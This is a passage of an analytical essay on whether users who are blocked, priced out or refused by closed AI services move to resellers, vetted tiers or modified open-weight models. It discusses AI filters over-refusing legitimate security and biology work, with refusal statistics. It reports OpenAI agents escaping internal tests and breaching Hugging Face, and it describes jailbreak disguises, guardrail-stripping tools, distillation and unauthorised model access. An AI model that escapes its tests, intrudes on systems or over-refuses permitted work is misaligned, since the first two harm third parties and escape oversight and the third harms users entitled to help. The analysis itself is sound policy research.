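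Customers of the resellers often got worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though it passed the fingerprint test on all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

The resellers didn't make the models consistently more willing to help with harmful requests. The team sent the models requests disguised to get past their refusals and scored the answers, with higher scores meaning more harmful. In one test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI, both very low. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most effective disguise scored 0.90 on Google's own service and only about 0.67 through the resellers, perhaps because the weakened model gave less useful answers. On this evidence,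 buying from a reseller is a poor way to get a model without safeguards, but it does make it harder for the provider to see who is asking.

The prices suggest that many of these customers wanted access rather than a discount. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, another charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, and one charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Somebody with an accepted card and an address in a supported country would have no reason to pay a reseller these prices. Resellers also advertise discounts, so some customers probably come for the lower price.

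The audit can't be used to estimate a displacement rate, because its sample consists of researchers who published code that used an API. That leaves out anyone who had switched to a local copy or abandoned a project. The audit does show that some people want a particular closed model enough to buy access from an anonymous seller, even when free open-weight models are available. This makes sense for researchers, since a study of GPT-5 has to be run on GPT-5.

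### When NBC left iTunes

None of this evidence follows the same people before and after they lost access. Studies from other industries come closer. The American television network NBC stopped selling its programmes on Apple's iTunes store in December 2007 and resumed in September 2008. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010) used this gap to measure what buyers did when they lost this lawful source. They compared piracy of NBC's shows on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, with piracy of competing producers' shows that iTunes still sold. Anything that affected all television piracy, such as a holiday, would have shown up in both groups.

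Piracy of NBC's content rose by about 11% relative to the comparison group. Because NBC's shows already had a huge number of illegal downloads, the increase came to about 48,000 downloads a day, roughly twice the number of purchases the same content had been getting on iTunes. The displacement rate was therefore about 200% when measured in episodes. It can exceed 100% because a buyer who has learned to use BitTorrent can download more episodes than they would have paid for. The rate could have been much lower if measured in people.

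Sales of NBC's DVDs didn't change, so there was no sign that people who lost the cheap, convenient iTunes versions turned to the more expensive lawful alternative. When the programmes returned to iTunes, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. People who have gone to the trouble of finding a substitute may keep using it. If the same is true of AI, some users may not return when a provider lifts a country block.

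The 11% increase in piracy can't simply be applied to AI, because the displacement rate depends on how popular the substitute already is. Pirated NBC episodes outnumbered purchased ones by more than seventeen to one, so a small percentage increase in piracy could exceed all the lost sales. In the earlier invented example, a closed service handled 1,000 requests and unsafeguarded copies handled 50. If the service closed and use of the copies rose by 11%, the copies would gain five or six requests, a displacement rate of about half a per cent.

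### When a website starts checking ages

American age-verification laws offer a more recent comparison. Many states now require pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the most popular site, complied, and in most of these states it did so by blocking all visitors. Some competitors ignored the laws. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, David Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to see what people looked for afterwards. They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that had none, weighted to match that state's earlier search pattern.

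Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. It is tempting to read this as nearly everyone moving to the unregulated site, but the percentages have different bases. The share that moved is

(0.481 × earlier searches for the non-complying site) / (0.51 × earlier searches for Pornhub).

That would be 94% if the two sites had been equally popular, and 47% if the non-complying site had started with half as many searches. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, because regular visitors don't need to search. People who looked for a VPN may have used it to return to Pornhub through another state, much as some people in China use one to reach ChatGPT.

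This case resembles a country block more closely than the iTunes case does. The substitute was free, took seconds to reach and offered much the same thing. The same is true of a foreign chatbot, but not of an AI model that users run on their own computers. The study is therefore better evidence that excluded users move to another hosted service than that they download a copy.

### From movement to a displacement rate

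Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, asking whether better locks or cameras just send burglars next door. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found some displacement in 26% of 574 observations and the opposite in 27%, where crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't targeted. The 26% doesn't measure how much crime moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to another place was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

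Displacement may well be higher online, because an internet user can change services in a minute, while a burglar has to travel and learn a new area. A burglary that moves to the next street also does about as much harm as it would have done in the first, so partial displacement still leaves people better off. But someone who moves from a filtered service to an unsafeguarded copy may do more harm than before, so even partial displacement could leave people worse off.

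All three studies measured movement to the nearest substitute. The displacement rate here also depends on how many of those who move end up with an unsafeguarded copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people excluded by a country block switch to something else, and that one in twenty of those who switch choose such a copy. The displacement rate is then 2.5%. If a weaker copy does 60 units of harm per use, as assumed earlier, this is well below the 17% threshold for a service whose safeguards stop 90% of the harm, but above the 1.7% threshold for one whose safeguards stop 99%. Half is a plausible guess given what happened with the age-verification laws. There is no comparable evidence for the one in twenty, and that share would probably be very different for students in Minsk than for professional fraudsters there.

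## Vetted tiers and refused requests

A provider may accept a user's card and country but refuse what they ask the model to do. That user has a more specific reason than a student in Minsk to look for a model that doesn't refuse. But many such users are doing honest work, and providers now run vetted tiers to keep them as customers. How well these tiers work depends on whom the filters refuse and how hard it is for honest users to get approval.

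### What the default filters block

A default filter acts on the text of a request, regardless of who sent it. In July 2026, Anthropic divided the cybersecurity work its filters blocked into two categories. Prohibited use covers work that hardly anyone does for a good reason, such as writing ransomware. An ordinary application for vetted access couldn't unlock it. High-risk dual use covers work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a software flaw. Vetted users could ask for permission to do this work.

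The dual-use category is broad. Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Fable 5.2, released in November, won't carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), write exploits or help with most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Programmers can still use the general models to review code and fix known flaws.

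Filters refuse honest users for two reasons. Sometimes a filter misclassifies a harmless request as an attack. At other times it correctly detects an attack technique, but nothing in the text shows whether the user has permission to use it. Better filters can reduce the misclassifications, but an authorised penetration test and a real break-in may involve the same commands, so the provider has to know something about the user to tell them apart.

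In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share changes. The filter blocked the question, in what looks like a misreading. AppSec Santa (2026) had a different problem when Claude Code refused to explain which files a new worm was searching, although the worm targeted Claude Code itself. These are individual accounts, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

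Anthropic has narrowed its filters twice since it launched Fable 5. It wrote in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. In early testing of Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60%. If both figures measured the same thing, the total drop would be about 84%. But part of the first drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable look for software flaws, so fewer blocks don't necessarily mean that the filters have become better at recognising attackers.

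### Why most refused users are honest

Even an accurate filter refuses many more honest users than attackers if attackers are rare. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask a model for help with security in a month, and 100 of them are attackers. The filter refuses 95% of the attackers and 2% of everyone else. It therefore refuses 95 attackers and 1,998 honest users, so more than 95% of the people it refuses are honest.

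In general, let p be the share of users who are attackers, h the share of attackers the filter refuses, and f the share of honest users it refuses. The number of honest users refused for every attacker refused is

f × (1 − p) / (h × p).

The table keeps h at 95% and f at 2% and changes only how common attackers are.

| Attackers among 100,000 users | Attackers refused | Honest users refused | Honest users refused per attacker |
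|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 2 |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 21 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 2,000 | 210 |

The number of honest users refused is nearly the same in every row because it depends almost entirely on f. Cutting f by 60%, to 0.8%, would reduce that number to about 800, or eight for each attacker in the middle row.

A provider can usually catch more attackers by making the filter stricter, but then it also refuses more honest users. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99 of the 100 attackers instead of 95 but wrongly refuses 5% of honest users instead of 2%. The provider stops four more attackers and turns away about 3,000 more honest users. That may be worth it if one of the four could build a biological weapon, but probably not if all four want to deface websites. Anthropic made this kind of trade when it launched Fable 5. It wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had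 tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Its rules now govern access to Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for people who defend computer systems. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue offers general models, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuse far fewer requests.

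Removing the filters makes little difference to the riskiest requests, because the general model still refuses them. When OpenAI tested requests such as chaining exploits and bypassing a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on the ordinary service and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test and limited it to advanced techniques, so Blue may help much more with routine defensive work such as studying malware.

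Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI checks who they are, asks for legal declarations and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individuals to use a hardware security key, a device that makes an account harder to steal. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the rules OpenAI published in June, limited users to systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. It also barred them from reselling their access or building it into a product for customers. Buying a larger contract didn't guarantee approval for the specialised model.

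By September 3, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gives priority to American water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. In a separate offer to American government bodies, OpenAI dropped its monthly fee of $15 per user and halved the price of usage, but kept Red at the standard commercial price. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the foreign defenders with access.

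OpenAI tightened its terms for independent researchers in November. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, from November 20, individuals could no longer use Blue through the API. Their keys would still work, but the model would go back to refusing the usual requests. They could keep Blue by working through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, or get API access by moving to a business account. OpenAI also announced that it would train its models on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. Such sessions can contain details of unfixed flaws. After protests, OpenAI promised a way to opt out, but some specialists had already said online that they would leave the programme.

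### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic first offered Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable, through Project Glasswing. The project started with about 50 organisations and added 150 more in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two.

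| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | Identity, account security, legal declarations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits, authorised attacks | The same, with separate approval for the tier |
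| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business registration, account security, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Proof of testing work, background checks, controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank networks | Stricter device security, review with the US government |

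Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that high demand is slowing Red Team responses. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with professional certificates, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Individuals can't get this tier.

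Applicants also need a paid plan before they can take the identity check. On Claude Pro, Mythos models work only with usage credits, so an independent researcher may pass every check and still have to pay more than the $20 subscription to use the model.

Approval for one tier doesn't allow a user to do the work permitted in the next. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 plan and carry out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each of ten challenges. When the user had no approval, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An impostor with Defense Access, the lowest tier, would thus gain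 much less than one with Red Team Access, the middle tier, at least for this kind of attack.

Anthropic also serves defenders by giving them the results of the model's work without letting them prompt it. Companies with an enterprise plan can use Claude Security to have Mythos scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They don't have to join the verification programme to use the scanner. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a user who can't write prompts can't ask for an exploit. The scanner works well for routine checks, but an investigator working during an attack needs to ask questions that its designers didn't plan for.

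### Vetted access for biology

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. By September 2026, the company had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more scientists. Approved researchers can use Mythos for professional research and development, but the safeguards in other fields stay on. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't relax the biology filters.

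Most people who ask about biology don't need this programme. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change to the filters that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Users should therefore get more direct answers about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but Fable still sends questions about life-science research to an Opus model.

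Scientists outside the programme may lose a good deal. When Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. Outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic chose the task and reported the results. A biologist who is refused access can use an open-weight model instead, but it probably won't design these proteins as well.

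### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run its own code on a company machine. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend, working much faster than people could. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a record of more than 17,000 actions that investigators had to sort through.

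The company also used AI for this. Its staff first tried closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, which blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. With its help, they reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

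Hugging Face saw a second advantage in running the model itself, because the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed on its systems. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and shared feedback with the providers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

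The case is good evidence that filters can push a legitimate user from closed services to an open-weight model. The same people tried closed models first, met refusals, and switched within days, a sequence that can't be seen in OpenRouter's usage totals. But one case can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face is unusually well placed to switch, since it distributes open models, employs experts in running them and owns suitable hardware. It also benefits commercially when people conclude that they need open models. Under the company's post, one reader asked what smaller victims should do, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. Few small companies would have them set up when an attack begins.

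The case also doesn't show a move to a copy without safeguards. Hugging Face did not report altering GLM-5.2, and analysing a log is harmless, so a model could help with it and still refuse to write an exploit. At the time, the company suspected that the attackers had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. But the attackers turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from internal tests and so hadn't needed a public copy of any model's weights.

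Sacks's example of a developer who said Kimi K3 fixed 15 bugs is much weaker evidence, because nobody appears to have verified the report. Without the prompts and the code, outsiders can't tell whether the closed models refused the whole job or only one wording of it, or whether K3's fixes worked.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

An earlier case involved people writing fiction with AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. Its maker, Latitude, used OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model. In April 2021, after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children, Latitude added a filter to block such material. Tom Simonite reported in Wired the following month that players were angry about false alarms. Some complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop". Players also objected that Latitude's staff might read their private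 stories.

Some of these players moved to NovelAI, a rival service that opened that June. It ran models based on open weights from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and promised uncensored writing and encrypted storage. Others used KoboldAI, free software that can run such models on a home computer. The open models were much smaller than GPT-3, so players accepted weaker writing to avoid the filter and the moderators.

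Unlike Hugging Face, these users were ordinary customers, and many of them replaced the service with another website. The case also shows how quickly a new service can appear when many users are unhappy at once. Nobody seems to have counted how many left, or how many of those had wanted the material the filter was meant to stop. A writer who left because of a false alarm and a person who left to generate abusive stories would look the same in NovelAI's sales, but only the second would count as harmful displacement.

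### Vetted access as a remedy

Vetting adds a second check for people whom the filter has refused. In the earlier example, the filter refused 1,998 honest users and 95 attackers. Suppose 1,000 of those honest users and 50 of those attackers apply for a vetted tier, and the provider approves 90% of the honest applicants and 4% of the attackers. The vetted tier then admits 900 honest users and two attackers. About 1,100 honest users still can't do their work on the service, and most of them never applied.

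Some people don't apply because they need an answer today, don't know that the tier exists, or think the paperwork isn't worth it for one question. Others can't find the right form. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that most prompts to Opus 4.8 failed. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor didn't yet offer a way to apply. Anthropic now accepts some applications through other companies' platforms, so Cursor users may now be able to apply.

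Independent researchers find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate, because they have no company registration or security department. Anthropic excludes them from Red Team Access, although some of them write exploits for a living and report the flaws they find. Verification can also fail for no clear reason. One researcher wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that OpenAI had refused them access even though its identity check succeeded, while Anthropic had approved them immediately. The post is one unverified complaint, but it suggests that providers can reach opposite decisions about the same applicant.

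Country rules can exclude even people with the right credentials. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so a qualified defender in Kenya would have had to wait. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is plausible for work that Blue still refuses, such as writing exploits, but it doesn't show how many attackers use these modified models.

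The main drawback of making approval easier is that more impostors could get in. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form, OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. A criminal can set up a company, borrow someone's credentials or take over an approved account, and unauthorised users have already gained access to a Mythos model. An impostor could do more damage with a vetted model than with a copy run at home, because the vetted model is usually stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep monitoring users after approving them. Anthropic also limits how many people in an organisation can use its higher tiers, and requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days or stop using them.

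Monitoring is the main advantage of vetted access over an open-weight model, but the records it requires deter some defenders. An investigator with a client's stolen passwords, or a researcher with an unpublished flaw, has good reason not to send them to another company. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data unless their organisation has an exemption, and it plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control. This might have addressed Hugging Face's concern about its credentials, though an independent researcher is unlikely to qualify.

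The quality of the models gives defenders a reason to accept these conditions. Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic also says that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. These are the company's own figures and don't show what the same teams would have found with an open-weight model. Still, organisations that work on security all year can wait two weeks for better results, and many clearly do.

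Vetted access is a good remedy for these organisations. It doesn't bring back attackers who have moved to modified copies, and isn't meant to. It works least well in emergencies, because a hospital that applies on the day of an attack may wait two days for Defense Access even if everything goes well. Approving likely victims in advance would avoid this delay. OpenAI has begun to do this by promising Daybreak Blue to every American government body whose identity it has verified, and providers could make the same offer to hospitals, small banks and the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

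## Where unsafeguarded copies come from and how much they are used

Model copies without safeguards come from leaks, from open-weight models that users alter, and from new models that developers train on a closed model's answers. Nearly all the copies that anyone has counted are altered open-weight models, which people could make just as easily if closed services were free.

### Leaked weights

NovelAI, the fiction service that attracted players from AI Dungeon, added an image generator on October 3, 2022, with subscriptions at $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers attacked the company's server and released the image model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), which uses the leak to study the market for anime pictures. Anyone could then make the same kind of picture at home without paying NovelAI.

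The price probably explains the downloads better than the break-in, because someone who only wanted to avoid a $10 fee had easier options than hacking a company. Strict filtering is also an unlikely reason, since the paid service already produced sexual anime images. After the leak, people made the files easier to use. One person posted a version whose name suggested that it could run on graphics cards with little memory. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, demanded its removal and listed 23 other copies in a notice that GitHub (2022) published. Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same person distributing its model before. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* lists another complaint from NovelAI that month. NovelAI later published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use.

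Price played no part in the LLaMA leak, because Meta charged nothing for the language model. When Meta announced it in February 2023, the company sent the weights only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Within about a week, a user of the forum 4chan had posted the files as a torrent, which lets people download from one another instead of from a central server. The post appeared in a thread for people who tested chatbots' roleplaying, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page, next to the application form, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

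Meta's application process for the first LLaMA model gave people whom Meta might reject, or who didn't want to wait, a reason to download the leaked torrent instead. The restriction was also hard to enforce, because every approved applicant received the whole model and any one of them could leak it. Meta hadn't trained the model to refuse requests, so the leaked copies were unsafeguarded even before anyone altered them.

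Mistral AI, a French developer, had a similar problem in January 2024, when one of its older models appeared on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

### Reaching a service without taking the model

Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview even though Anthropic kept its weights on machines it controlled or trusted. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location, partly from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks.

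There was no report that anyone took the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off the group, though the headline calls this a leak. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group got in.

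| Case | Price | Who had permission to use it | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, 2022 | $10 to $25 a month | Any subscriber, through a service | Weights and code |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Free | Approved applicants, as files | Weights |
| An older Mistral model, 2024 | Not public | Some early customers | Weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not on general sale | About 40 companies, through a service | Use of the service, with no weights reported |

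Nobody appears to have publicly leaked the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A government or criminal group that stole them would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so undetected thefts are possible. But ordinary users have no leaked copy of Claude or GPT to switch to when prices rise.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that Anthropic asked for the removal of more than 8,000 copies but said the leak included no model weights. People can't run Claude on their own computers with only the tool's source code.

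A leak of a frontier model would also help fewer people than the LLaMA leak did. LLaMA's smallest version had 7 billion weights and could run on a home computer, but a model as large as Kimi K3 could not. Reputable hosts would be unlikely to sell access to stolen weights, so the main users would probably be governments, companies willing to break the law and well-funded criminals. Those groups could do a great deal of harm, but the price of a subscription would rarely be their reason for using the leaked model.

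### Modified copies of open models

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) gives the most detailed count of modified copies. By September 9, 2025, Hugging Face had 8,608 repositories (download pages) for language models apparently altered to refuse less. They came from 1,303 accounts and made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

Sokhansanj found the 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". The search terms also included "roleplay", which could bring in storytelling models that still refuse dangerous requests. The search would miss altered models with other labels. Many of the repositories contain the same model in different formats, and one account that specialises in converting models held 1,593 of them. The number of distinct modified models is therefore well below 8,608.

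To check whether the labels were accurate, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify whether each answer complied, fully or partly. GPT-5's classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The difference was larger for requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people. Unmodified models complied with almost none of these, and modified models with more than three-quarters. Bigger modified models didn't consistently comply more often, and some with about 14 billion weights complied as often as others with 70 billion.

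These averages measure only how willing the models were to comply. An answer could count as compliant even if it was wrong or no better than a web search. Some requests, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, were unsafe only under particular countries' rules. The comparison also didn't match each modified model with its own original, so some of the gap could come from differences between model families. But these weaknesses seem too small to explain a gap of 60 percentage points, so most models advertised as uncensored probably do refuse much less.

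The sample is less typical of what people download, because Sokhansanj favoured larger and newer models within each family. The smallest model tested had about 14 billion weights, while the most common size on Hugging Face was 8.1 billion, with files that typically took up about 16 gigabytes. A model of that size fits on many gaming graphics cards, or on weaker hardware after compression. This supports the earlier expectation that people who run modified copies at home mostly use small ones.

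WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that by 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that the developer of one modification tool said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The download figure is his own, and he has an interest in showing that his tool is popular.

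| Source | What it covers | Models or repositories | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Language models on Hugging Face labelled with words that suggest fewer refusals | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| WXXI News, 2026 | Models on Hugging Face altered by one method | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| The Irish Times, 2026 | Models made with one tool, according to its author | Over 3,500 | 13 million |

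The three rows probably overlap, so adding them up would count some models more than once. The 6,000 in the second row doesn't mean a decline from 8,608, because Sokhansanj's search covered every method. The clearest sign of growth is the tenfold increase within the second row, though that could partly reflect a change in which method people prefer.

The supply of modified models seems to follow the release of new open models. Sokhansanj linked jumps in the monthly count to the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and a model from Mistral in 2023, and attributed a slowdown in 2025 to a shortage of notable new models. The share of modified repositories based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, as Qwen became more popular worldwide. The tool's author told The Irish Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.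 Hobbyists who alter each new model as soon as it appears would do so without a price rise at OpenAI, although a price rise could lead more people to download the modified models.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Companies also use distillation legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own best model.

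A model trained on a closed model's outputs can learn how the original solves problems or writes code, but the filters stay on the provider's machines. The new model picks up the original's refusals only if the training data contains examples of them, and a developer who wants useful answers has reason to leave them out. If the developer then publishes the weights without adding its own safety training, people can download a model with some of the closed model's abilities and few of its safeguards.

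One result in Sokhansanj's test suggests that distillation can produce a model with weak refusals even when nobody intends this. DeepSeek trained a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. The distilled model complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while the other four unmodified models each complied with 18% or less. But R1 is itself an open-weight model, so this is not an example of distillation losing a closed model's safeguards.

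The OECD records that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude through large networks of accounts. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in total. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like those of busy customers. Anthropic argued that models made this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards.

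The Chinese government has rejected such allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic holds the account records. Even if Anthropic's claims are true, it is unclear how much Claude's answers improved the companies' models, since the companies also do their own research. Tom's Hardware says it is speculation that distillation played a role in Kimi K3. It also cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used other firms' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

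Higher prices wouldn't do much to stop distillation. Suppose each of the 16 million answers was 2,000 tokens long, an invented figure. At $20 per million output tokens, the later price of Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost $640,000. Even at ten times that price, the total would be $6.4 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading model. Such an increase would burden ordinary customers far more than imitators.

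Country restrictions make it harder to register accounts, but they could also create another source of training data. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with closed models. Anthropic can ban accounts for suspicious questions, but these logs may come from legitimate users asking ordinary ones. Resellers in excluded countries handle many such conversations and could sell them. If they do, some users who turn to resellers because of a country restriction help build open substitutes. Nobody appears to have measured how often resellers sell their logs.

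### What downloads and servers reveal about use

Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of modified models, about 12% more than the 38.4 million for a single unmodified model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top 20 accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads of modified models, and the top five supplied 60.6%.

Download counts can't be converted directly into user counts. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model, and the same person may download it again on a new computer. A program that starts a fresh cloud machine every hour and downloads the model each time would produce about 730 downloads a month for one user. Taking two invented averages as examples, 43.1 million downloads would mean about 4.3 million users at 10 downloads each, or about 430,000 at 100 each. Some of those people would have tried the model once and deleted it.

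The count can also understate use, because one person can download a modified copy and run it as a chat service for thousands of others. Figures were unavailable for 9.7% of the repositories, and the total excludes other websites and copies that people pass directly to each other. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a mainstream host, in October 2025. People who leave a paid service for another model on OpenRouter are therefore unlikely to end up with a modified one. However, companion and adult chat websites may run their own modified models, which OpenRouter's list wouldn't include.

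For 293 days, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys observed open models that people were running with Ollama and had left accessible from the internet, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. About 30% of the host machines were in China and about 20% in the United States. The researchers found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the model's guardrails.

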